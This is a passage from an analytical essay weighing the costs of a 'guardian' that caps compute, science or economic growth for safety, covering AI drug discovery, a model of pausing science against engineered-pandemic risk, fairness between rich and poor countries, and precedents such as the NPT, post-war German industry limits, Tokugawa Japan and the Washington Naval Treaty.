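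Wealth lengthens lives even without new science, because it pays for food, sanitation and clinics. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) assumes that half of the rise in life expectancy comes directly from science and the other half from economic growth, to which science also contributes. On that assumption, a guardian that left science alone but stopped people from getting richer would still prevent about half of the gain in life expectancy.

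A cap on compute would slow medicine mainly by holding back AI, which has so far helped mainly by speeding up the search for new drugs. The best example is rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein to target and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

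Testing the drug in people has taken much longer. Its first human trial began in 2022, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. In a later trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The final trial began in September 2026, and its main results are expected in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. No AI-discovered drug has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) yet. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and the FDA is expected to decide on it in early 2027. However, a research chief at the company that discovered the pill doubts that it counts as AI-discovered.

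Drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety, phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in larger groups. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes an analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which matches the historical rate of around 40%.

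*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains the results by what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing safe ones. Phase 2 tests whether attacking the molecule's target helps patients, a question AI has not yet made easier to answer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives AI less credit for the good phase 1 results because most of these programmes chose well-understood targets, where safety problems are rarer. Ten drugs are too few to draw conclusions about phase 2.

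Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail in phase 2 or 3. Typically about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so 6–7% pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, 7–9% would pass all three. Doubling the phase 2 rate would double the number of successful drugs, but AI would have to predict which treatments work in sick people to achieve that.

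More compute does not remove the wait either. Each patient in rentosertib's final trial has to take the pill or the placebo for a year. For cancer drugs, the three phases take 10.8 years on average. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

Mathematics has no such bottleneck. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).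 A guardian that stopped the training of better models would soon start to lose results like this, while the loss to medicine would take a decade or more to show.

It could still be the larger loss. The drugs now in trials came from much weaker AI than today's; zasocitinib, for example, dates from 2020. An AI system that could predict which drugs work would raise the success rate in phase 2 trials. Treatments for ageing would probably still be slow to test, because the best evidence that they work is that people live longer.

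On present evidence, a compute cap would delay each drug by about three years and keep some drugs from being discovered. An exemption for medical AI, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, could avoid much of that harm, but it would not help if the big advances were going to come from general-purpose systems above the threshold.

### Research that a guardian would want to stop

Some medical research involves the technologies a guardian exists to control. A biologist who alters a virus to learn which mutations help it spread may be preparing a vaccine, but an attacker could use the same results to decide what to build. Clancy's main worry is synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and viruses, which may soon let small groups design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. The main obstacle to making biological weapons has been a lack of laboratory skill rather than of materials, and AI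 tutors could help people acquire that skill.

The dangers also spread faster than the benefits. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, but Clancy estimates that a useful discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in the leading countries and another 54 to reach the average person.

If the guardian could restrict only work on pathogens, rich countries might lose little in ordinary years. In Murphy and Topel's figures for the United States, infections (including AIDS, pneumonia and influenza) account for less than 6% of the value of cutting all deaths by 10%. Heart disease and strokes account for 31%, and cancer for 25%. But infections kill a much larger share of people in poor countries, and in a bad natural pandemic, missing vaccines would lead to many deaths in any country.

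A narrow restriction might not stay narrow, either. Gene therapies, for example, often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so rules against engineering viruses could easily restrict them too. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them, and that attempts to keep military science secret work for perhaps five years. His view may be too pessimistic for a guardian with far greater powers than any government of the 1950s, but if he is right, a permanent restriction might provide only about five years of protection.

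### What a year without science would do

Clancy's model puts the benefits and dangers of science on one scale. It compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause has three effects:

- After 74 years, growth slows for one year, which leaves income 0.25% lower from then on.
- Also after 74 years, progress in health falls about seven months behind.
- A dangerous period, in which many people can make engineered viruses, begins a year later than it otherwise would. Clancy expects it around 2038.

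A simplified version shows where the break-even risk comes from. Suppose parents can pause science for a year, and their child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. Let d be a person's extra chance per year of dying in an engineered pandemic, and U the value of a whole life.

1. Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU.
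2. The grandchild gains from the extra year of science. Clancy uses log utility and sets the value of a healthy year at 2 units, so 0.25% more income adds about 0.125% to the value of a life.
3. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy attributes 56% of that rise to science, which makes a year of science worth about 69 days of life, or 0.26%.
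4. The two sides are equal when 2d = 0.125% + 0.26%, so d is about 0.19%.

The full model covers everyone and discounts the future by 2% a year to account for the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. Benefits 74 years away therefore count for only 22% of their value. The break-even risk still hardly changes, at 0.13% or 0.15% a year depending on how Clancy models health.

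Clancy bases his estimate of the actual risk on a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and biosecurity experts debated each other and then gave their estimates. He had to infer yearly risks from their answers to broader questions.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent to one more pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 | Every 48 years | Every 2.5 years |
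| Added chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value the long-run future must have for a pause to be worthwhile, in years of the world's present wellbeing | 19,000–91,000 | 95–472 |

Both estimates of the added chance of death are well below the break-even risk. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation, pausing science would do more harm than good, even if the experts' forecast is right.

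Existential risk can reverse this result. In the version of the model with more realistic health gains, and on the experts' forecast, a year of science adds about as much wellbeing as the world now enjoys in eight days, while a year's delay avoids a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction. Eight days multiplied by 4,375 is about 95 years, so the delay is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the present, and many people would say it is. On the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years of the present.

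Clancy sides with the superforecasters. In the tournament, the people who best predicted what others would say tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, but admits that even this small chance could decide the matter if the losses were large enough. The sample included only 14 biosecurity experts, so it seems unwise to rely heavily on either group.

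Clancy's figures allow a rough estimate of the effects of a permanent cap, which is a much bigger step than a one-year pause. If the guardian stopped science for good just before the dangerous period, the experts' forecast implies that people would avoid a 2.8% chance of dying in an engineered pandemic during a 73-year life. Such a death would take away half of that life on average, so the cap would save them about 1.4% of a lifetime. But each year of lost science would deprive later generations of health and income worth about 0.39% of a lifetime, so the losses would exceed the savings within four years. After that, the cap could do more good than harm only by reducing the risk of extinction. The experts' forecast implies a 2.3% chance of extinction per century, and the superforecasters' forecast implies a 0.016% chance.

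This assumes that stopping science would delay the danger. Clancy also considers the possibility that the necessary discoveries are already published, and that only better AI is needed for more people to use them. In that case, pausing biology would give up the benefits of science without improving safety, and the guardian would do better to cap compute and leave the laboratories open.

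## What would a cap do to the gap between rich and poor countries?

Rich and poor countries would lose different amounts of income and health, and the difference would depend on the form of the cap. A common ceiling at the level of today's richest countries would let poor countries catch up. If the guardian froze each country at its current level, today's gaps would become permanent. A cap on each country's share would keep countries in the same ranking even while everyone got richer.

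### Three caps and three countries

In 2022, GDP per head was about $52,000 in the United States, $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India, according to a chart in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose that without a cap the American figure would grow by 2% a year and the other two by 4%, because copying technology is easier than inventing it. After fifty years, the three countries would stand as follows:

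| | United States | China | India | American income as a multiple of Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $52,000 | $19,000 | $7,000 | 7.4 |
| No cap | $140,000 | $135,000 | $50,000 | 2.8 |
| Common ceiling at the richest level | $52,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 | 1.0 |
| Each country frozen at its own level | $52,000 | $19,000 | $7,000 | 7.4 |
| Fixed shares of a total that grows by 2% | $140,000 | $51,000 | $19,000 | 7.4 |

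Under the common ceiling, China reaches the American level after 26 years and India after 51. Both may take longer, because poor countries grow partly by selling to rich ones, whose demand would stop rising.

Fixed shares, which the Washington Naval Treaty used for battleships, keep the ratio between incomes constant but widen the gap in dollars, here from $45,000 to $121,000. They are also harder on countries with fast-growing populations than the table suggests. If world output grows by 2% a year and a country's population grows by 2.5%, a fixed share of output makes its people poorer.

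The cap that is best for poor countries is bad for the guardian, because a rival's strength depends on its total output. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so with American incomes its economy would be more than four times as large. The guardian could instead cap national output, but a cap at the American total would hold India at about $12,000 per head, which is less than China already has.

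A cap on potential rivals alone would spare most poor countries, apart from the loss of the capped countries' inventions and custom.

### What the poorest would lose

The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people in extreme poverty in 2026 at 811 million, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. The poverty line is $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, 43% of people live below it, according to Our World in Data, which publishes the Bank's figures. In South Asia, fewer than 2% do, though more than 80% live on between $3 and $10 a day.

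Freezing growth in 1950 would have done enormous harm. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* reports that about 60% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950, compared with 10% in 2025. If that share had never fallen, nearly five billion people would be in extreme poverty today.

A freeze now would hurt the very poorest less, at least at first, because growth has largely stopped reaching them. The extreme poverty rate has not fallen since 2019, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news summary of the World Bank's latest report. If economies keep growing as they did between 2015 and 2024, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than now, because populations are growing fastest where poverty is worst. By then, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or war-torn places, or both.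 A cap would take away these countries' chance of eventually growing as China did, and it would do nothing to end the wars in some of them.

Under log utility, a 10% cut in income lowers everyone's utility by the same 0.105 units, contrary to the common claim that losing a given percentage of income hurts the poor more than the rich. That claim does hold if γ = 2, because the harm is then inversely proportional to income, and a 10% cut hurts the average Indian 7.4 times as much as the average American.

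Basic needs are a simpler reason to think the poor lose more. If bare survival costs $2 a day, someone who lives on $3 has $1 left for everything else, and a 10% cut in income takes 30% of that dollar. The average American, on about $142 a day, loses about 10% of what is left after survival. If we apply log utility only to income above $2, the cut does more than three times as much harm to the poorer person.

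The same cap also causes a larger percentage loss in a country that would otherwise have been catching up. Under log utility and a 2% discount rate, Americans would give up 63% of their consumption every year to avoid a permanent freeze. Indians would give up about 85% if their country would otherwise have grown by 4% a year until it caught up with the United States, which would take about a century. Jones draws the related conclusion that poorer people would rationally accept larger gambles for the sake of growth.

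### Sharing out a capped total

A guardian that caps a total, whether of compute or of output, has to decide who gets how much of it. Climate negotiators have argued about a similar question since the early 1990s, because a limit on greenhouse gases is a limit on something that rich countries already use far more of. There are three main rules:

- **Present holdings.** Everyone keeps their current share. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came close to this for industrial countries, since it set their targets relative to what each had emitted in 1990. Heavy emitters could therefore go on emitting heavily. Russia, whose industry had collapsed since 1990, received rights to emissions that it no longer produced.
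- **Equal shares per person.** Nobody has a better claim to the atmosphere than anyone else. "Contraction and convergence", a plan from the Global Commons Institute in London, would start from present emissions and move to equal shares by an agreed date.
- **Need.** The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, such as those from a poor farmer's rice paddy, from luxury emissions, and argued that subsistence should come first. Kyoto partly followed this rule by setting no limits for developing countries.

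The next table applies the three rules to the combined output of the United States, China and India. Its version of the need rule guarantees everyone $10,000 and pays for it by taking the same percentage of whatever people have above that.

| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | $52,000 | $19,000 | $7,000 |
| Equal shares per person | $17,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |
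| Need first | $45,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 |

Equal shares would cost Americans two thirds of their income and make the Chinese slightly poorer. The need rule would cost Americans 13% and raise Indian incomes by over 40%. It would achieve much of what makes equal shares attractive at a small fraction of the cost, so a guardian that cared about poverty at all would probably start with the need rule.

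The climate talks also show how hard it is to get powerful countries to agree. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up on a common formula and let each country choose its own target. A guardian could not let countries choose their own limits, because they would then not be under a cap.

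Tradable quotas might make equal shares easier to accept. If every country received compute permits in proportion to its population, poor countries could sell the ones they did not need. But the strongest states and companies would be the keenest buyers, so trade would concentrate compute where the guardian least wants it. The guardian could limit how much any buyer may hold, but that would lower the price of permits.

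Limits on emissions are a poor comparison for caps on wealth. A country can cut its emissions and keep growing by switching to clean energy, but it has no similar way to keep growing under a cap on wealth. Those who lost out would also have a stronger complaint, because income pays for food and schools, while emissions are a harmful by-product that nobody wants.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

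The closest precedent for freezing an unequal distribution in the name of safety is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The treaty text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, whose first test came a little over two years before the cutoff.

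The five promise not to give anyone else nuclear weapons or help them build any (Article I). Everyone else promises not to acquire them (Article II) and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (Article III). In return, they get two promises:

- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Countries that can help others develop it must do so, with consideration for "the needs of the developing areas of the world".
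- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

The parties agreed to the treaty for 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Any amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, so the other parties cannot change the distribution by vote, but they can leave on three months' notice.

Four more countries have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for counting as a nuclear-weapon state. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine countries had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026.

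India has made the best-known charge of discrimination. Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the treaty approved the weapons of the five while they preached disarmament to everyone else, and that it left India between two nuclear powers, China and Pakistan. He asked why deterrence would not work in India if it works in the West.

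The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes a more general case. Unequal rules can be legitimate if they have a principled basis, writes Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. The basis here was the bargain, under which the inequality was supposed to end in disarmament. Instead, many non-nuclear states have come to see the treaty as a way to manage the status quo for the benefit of the five. They have four grievances:

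- Some countries have nuclear weapons and some have allies who do, but the rest have to trust in law and morality for their protection.
- The IAEA checks that others do not build weapons, but no agency checks that the five disarm.
- Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear states and voluntary for the five.
- The right to peaceful technology is shrinking. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the leading states now press others to do without them. At least eighteen countries, mostly rich and powerful, already enrich uranium. South Korea, a close American ally, resented having to forgo what Japan was allowed to do.

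The fourth grievance is the most relevant to a growth cap, because it shows a restriction on weapons spreading to a civilian industry.

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, the former American diplomat Ford (2011) defends the inequality most directly. He argues that if nuclear weapons threaten humanity's survival, it hardly matters whether their distribution is fair, and letting more countries have them would make the threat worse. He therefore considers an unfair outcome that avoids catastrophe "a perfectly good solution". He also points out that critics tend to describe the weapons as both decisive and useless, and that if they are useless, going without them is no great injustice.

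Ford is right that fairness is no reason to spread bombs, but his argument does not carry over easily to a growth cap. A country without nuclear weapons can still have good hospitals, and the treaty says that inspections must avoid hampering economic development. Non-nuclear states accepted inequality in weapons in exchange for freedom to develop, and a growth cap would deliberately take that freedom away.

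Ford accepts that complaints of unfairness will keep affecting nuclear diplomacy, whether they come from real resentment or serve as a cover for building bombs. He thinks they should not distract from results. But resentment can affect the results. Tannenwald notes that states not seeking a bomb also regularly complain about the treaty, and inspections and sanctions depend on their cooperation. A guardian strong enough to do without cooperation would have less to fear from resentment, but would need more force to govern.

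The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May with no agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

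The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed over much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely also disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) observes that the disputes over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses remained in November. The next review conference is in 2031.

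The treaty has still done much of its main job, which was to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that far fewer countries have them than analysts in the 1960s feared. So an unequal distribution can last for more than half a century even if the states that have the weapons neglect their side of the bargain. A guardian could therefore hope to keep its monopoly for a long time, but countries relying on its promises would have less reason to expect it to honor them.

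### The objection from justice

Under a growth cap, people who did little to create the danger would give up the most. Rich countries became rich without a cap and built most of the technologies that worry a guardian. A freeze would keep a Malawian farmer's grandchildren poor so that nobody could challenge the guardian. Three replies to this objection are worth testing.

**Catastrophe would kill the poor too.** This is true, and an engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few hospitals. If extinction were nearly certain without a cap, even a permanent freeze would leave the farmer's grandchildren better off. At lower risk, the reply shows only that poor people benefit from protection, not that they should sacrifice more for it than others do. It also gives no reason to prefer a freeze to a common ceiling, unless the freeze protects people better.

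**Rich countries could compensate poor ones.** Giving each of the 811 million extremely poor people a full $3 a day would cost about $890 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. But the guardian of a protective monopoly has no economic plan, so somebody else would have to organise the transfers. If the cap froze each country at its own level of wealth, large transfers would break the rules by making the recipients richer than the cap allows. A common ceiling would allow them, but if the rich had stopped growing, every dollar they gave would make them poorer than before. The fate of Article VI suggests that promises of this kind are weak when nobody can enforce them.

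**Growth itself may widen the gap.** World consumption has risen by 70% since 1990 while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. This is partly because anyone whose income rises above $3 a day is no longer counted in the group. On net, more than a billion people have left it, and they gained a great deal from growth.

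AI could widen the gap between countries much further. A Forethought essay asks whether the leading country in AI could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Countries' relative sizes stay the same if they all grow at the same steady rate, but a lead expands if growth speeds up as output rises. The essay illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k = 0.01. After 45 years, the first has grown tenfold to 20 while the second has reached only 1.8, so the lead has grown from twofold to elevenfold.

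Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. A country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the others if the others traded with one another. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

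The strongest check on a leading country is that others can copy its technology. They can buy and take apart its products, train their own AI on its AI's answers, or spy. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A country that was well ahead could then make its lead permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system.

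In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the race between a leader and a follower in more detail. Better AI is used more widely, and wider use generates experience that improves the AI. The leader's advantages in technology and in use both fade as the follower catches up. When there is plenty of hardware, the gap grows if the product of the two feedback effects exceeds the product of the two rates of fading. For example, if both advantages fade by 20% a year, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Feedback effects of 0.3 in each direction give 0.09, so the leader pulls away.

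Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two sides converged in only 20–24% of runs, depending on the scenario. In 39–62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a gap that large. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

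These shares depend on the model's assumptions and are not probabilities. Of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in AI directly speeds up the leader's further progress. Sytsma drew the parameter for this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value means an explosion, so about five runs in eight had one by assumption. Of the runs without an explosion, only 82, or about one in eighteen, produced a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly. Its results give good reason to think early leads could last, but mainly if AI can improve itself.

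Uncapped growth could leave poor countries with a tiny share of the world economy, though they might still be far richer than they are now. A family that escapes poverty is better off even if Americans become a thousand times richer. The gap matters more for power than for living standards, since a country with a hundred times another's income could probably dictate terms to it.

Even so, this reply supports capping the leading countries, not those trying to catch up. If the guardian were itself a leading country and kept growing, a cap on everyone else would block the diffusion that might otherwise have kept it from outgrowing the rest of the world.

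## What happened when states held down other states' industry or technology?

Several states have limited what others could build, though none had a guardian's powers, and the records allow at least rough estimates of the cost. The Allies capped German heavy industry after the Second World War. The Tokugawa shoguns kept large warships and most foreigners out of Japan for over two centuries. Five naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, and the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

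### German heavy industry

In March 1946, the four powers occupying Germany (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) adopted a plan to limit most of its industries. They wanted to prevent Germany from waging another war, to collect surplus machinery as reparations, and to keep Germans no richer than the average European outside Britain and the Soviet Union. In *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*, the American military government (OMGUS) explained the main difficulty, which was that nearly every industry that supports a modern war also supports people in peacetime.

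| Industry | Limit as a share of the pre-war level |
|---|---|
| Machine tools | 11% |
| Passenger cars | 16% |
| Steel output | 30% |
| Basic chemicals, including those for fertiliser | 40% |
| Electric power | 60% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 80% |

The steel limit was 5.8 million tons a year, compared with 19.2 million in 1936. The plan banned aircraft, seagoing ships and new aluminium, but let makers of furniture, glass and bicycles grow. The Allies expected industry as a whole to fall to 50–55% of its 1938 level.

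Former president Herbert Hoover toured Germany for President Truman in early 1947 and concluded that the plan could not work. In his report, which OMGUS's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) printed in full, he argued that it would leave Germany unable to feed itself. The country had grown about 85% of its own food in 1936. The loss of its eastern farmland and the cuts in fertiliser would bring that below 60%, so it would have to import over $1.25 billion of food a year. But the industries under the tightest limits had earned 60–70% of its export income, and Hoover did not believe light industry could make up the difference.

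Hoover warned that economic chains on Germany would "also keep Europe in rags". Because Germany could not yet pay its own way, American and British taxpayers were already spending nearly $600 million a year to prevent starvation in their two zones. Germany's neighbours were suffering too, because much of their machinery was German and they could not get spare parts. Germany had also bought over half of Turkey's exports and a third of Greece's.

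Hoover proposed abolishing the German armed forces and letting German industry recover under inspection. He thought about forty intelligent inspectors could make sure that nobody was producing arms. A guardian would face the same choice between monitoring growth and capping it, and Hoover thought monitoring was cheaper and sufficient.

He was probably right that the plan would have crippled a recovering Germany, but Germany had not recovered enough for the limits to matter much. According to *The Audit of Defeat*, a history of the post-war economy, steel output did not come close to 5.8 million tons until late 1948. Industrial output in the American and British zones was only 40% of its 1936 level in the third quarter of 1947, whereas the plan would have allowed 70–75%. Other problems held it back:

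- Bombing had wrecked the transport system. In the winter of 1946–47, coal piled up at the mines while factories elsewhere closed for lack of fuel.
- The occupation authorities banned imports of iron ore until 1948, and made foreigners pay for German goods in dollars, which they did not have.
- Money was nearly worthless, so companies hoarded materials instead of selling them.

The Allies eventually removed about 4% of West German industry's capital. The threat of dismantling led to the loss of almost another 3%, because companies would not repair or replace machines in factories they expected to lose. These losses were modest for such a severe plan. Most of the hardship Hoover saw came from the war and from other occupation policies, especially controls on trade.

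Even so, the plan lasted only seventeen months in its original form. In August 1947, the American and British governments raised the steel limit to 10.7 million tons for their two zones alone and allowed industry there to return to about its 1936 level. German History in Documents and Images' *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) explains that Germany could not regain economic health under the old plan, and that the rest of Europe could not fully recover without Germany. It adds that the old steel limit was too low even for the industries the plan permitted. The two governments went ahead despite French objections, recorded in *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry in their Zones* (1947).

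Experts cited in TIME's *ECONOMICS* thought West German mills would need until 1951 to reach the new limit, even with good luck, but the mills passed it in 1950. By then the Western Allies wanted a strong West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union, and they dropped the remaining limits on steel in the early 1950s, as West Germany and France joined a common market for coal and steel.

### Japan under the Tokugawa

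The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns from 1603 to 1868. They came closer to a protective monopoly within one country than any other government discussed here. After winning a long civil war, they imposed restrictions to stop any regional lord from starting another.

In 1609 the Tokugawa shoguns confiscated the large ships of Japan's western lords, and in 1635 they banned ships that could carry more than about 75 tonnes of rice, though they soon exempted merchant vessels. They licensed gunsmiths and restricted their output. They forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, and after 1639 the only Europeans they allowed to trade were the Dutch, who worked from a small artificial island at Nagasaki. The lords had to spend every other year in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, which used up much of their wealth.

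Japan still grew under these rules, but slowly. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates Japanese incomes from records of harvests, population and towns. In its estimates, income per person hardly changed between 1600 and 1721, when the population was growing fast, going from about $670 to $680 in 1990 dollars. It then rose to about $900 by 1846, an average of a little over 0.2% a year. Output figures for this period could be wrong by 5–15%, which is enough to hide a small rise or fall before 1721 but not enough to account for the later growth.

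Average British income rose from about $1,100 in 1600 to nearly $3,000 in 1850. The average Japanese income was about three fifths of the British one at the start of Tokugawa rule, and less than a third by the 1850s. These estimates contradict the historian Susan Hanley's 1983 argument that the Japanese lived as well as Westerners until the nineteenth century.

The best evidence of how much of the gap the restrictions caused comes from what happened when they ended. In 1853, an American squadron arrived to demand access to Japanese ports, and in 1859 foreign powers forced Japan to accept nearly free trade. Bernhofen and Brown (2019), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, treat this opening as a natural experiment. They use prices in Japan before it opened to value the goods it later imported and exported. From this they calculate that the Japanese would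 have needed extra income of at most 8–9% of GDP in 1851–53 to afford what trade would have given them.

On the figures above, a gain of that size would have closed only about 4% of the gap with Britain. But the method measures the benefit of trading goods at a given level of technology, and isolation also kept out steam engines, machine tools and people who knew how to build them. If the restrictions caused the whole difference between British and Japanese growth after 1600, which is a generous assumption, they cost Japan about half the income it could have had by 1850.

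That is surely too high. Few countries grew as fast as Britain, and many European countries that traded freely with it also fell behind. According to Bassino and colleagues, incomes in China and India tended to fall in the long run while Japan's rose. Japan's late growth came largely from rural cottage industry, which the shoguns' peace may have helped. Japan began to catch up only after the Meiji government, which replaced the shogun in 1868, reformed its institutions. The reforms followed so soon after the opening to trade that historians cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two. Bassino and colleagues still think trade probably helped speed up growth between 1846 and 1874.

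So the true cost was between a tenth and a half of Japanese income, probably much nearer a tenth in the early 1850s. The cost of restricting foreign knowledge depends on how much there is to learn from abroad. Japan's losses would have grown quickly if it had kept the restrictions, because industrial technology was improving faster than ever.

The Tokugawa system lasted more than two hundred years because no lord inside Japan could challenge it. But the shoguns could not control foreigners, and the system ended after foreign ships exposed how weak the government was. The government lifted its ban on large ships, and the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū bought Western weapons. Their armies overthrew the last shogun fifteen years after the Americans arrived.

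### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 cost much less because it limited weapons and did not restrict economies. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships, and the race took about a third of the Japanese government's budget in 1921. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

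The cap saved taxpayers money. American spending on the navy fell from about $650 million in 1921 to $333 million in 1923, though part of that drop would have followed the end of the First World War anyway. The cap hurt shipyards, steelworks and their employees. Britain also lost much of its capacity to make armour and heavy guns, and had trouble rebuilding that capacity when it rearmed in the 1930s. None of this noticeably affected national income, because battleships produce nothing that people consume.

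The competition moved to whatever the treaty did not limit. The treaty set a maximum size for cruisers but no maximum number, so the navies built dozens at that size until a 1930 treaty limited the number too. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Carriers then replaced battleships as the most important warships in the Pacific. The diplomats had put their strictest limits on a weapon that was about to become less important, and a guardian with a narrow list of dangerous technologies could easily do the same.

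Japanese naval officers disagreed about the treaty from the beginning. Its supporters pointed out that the United States had a far larger economy and would win any unrestricted arms race, so a limit of three fifths of the American fleet was a good deal for Japan. Its opponents resented the unequal ratio. They prevailed in the 1930s, and Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, which ended the treaty two years later.

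The supporters were right about the race. In July 1940, the US Congress approved a 70% expansion of the navy in a single law. This is good evidence that preserving supremacy would require economic caps, because the limit on weapons did not restrict how fast a rich country could build them once the limit expired. But capping the American economy in 1922 would have cost far more than every battleship in the world, and no government suggested it.

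### Advanced chips

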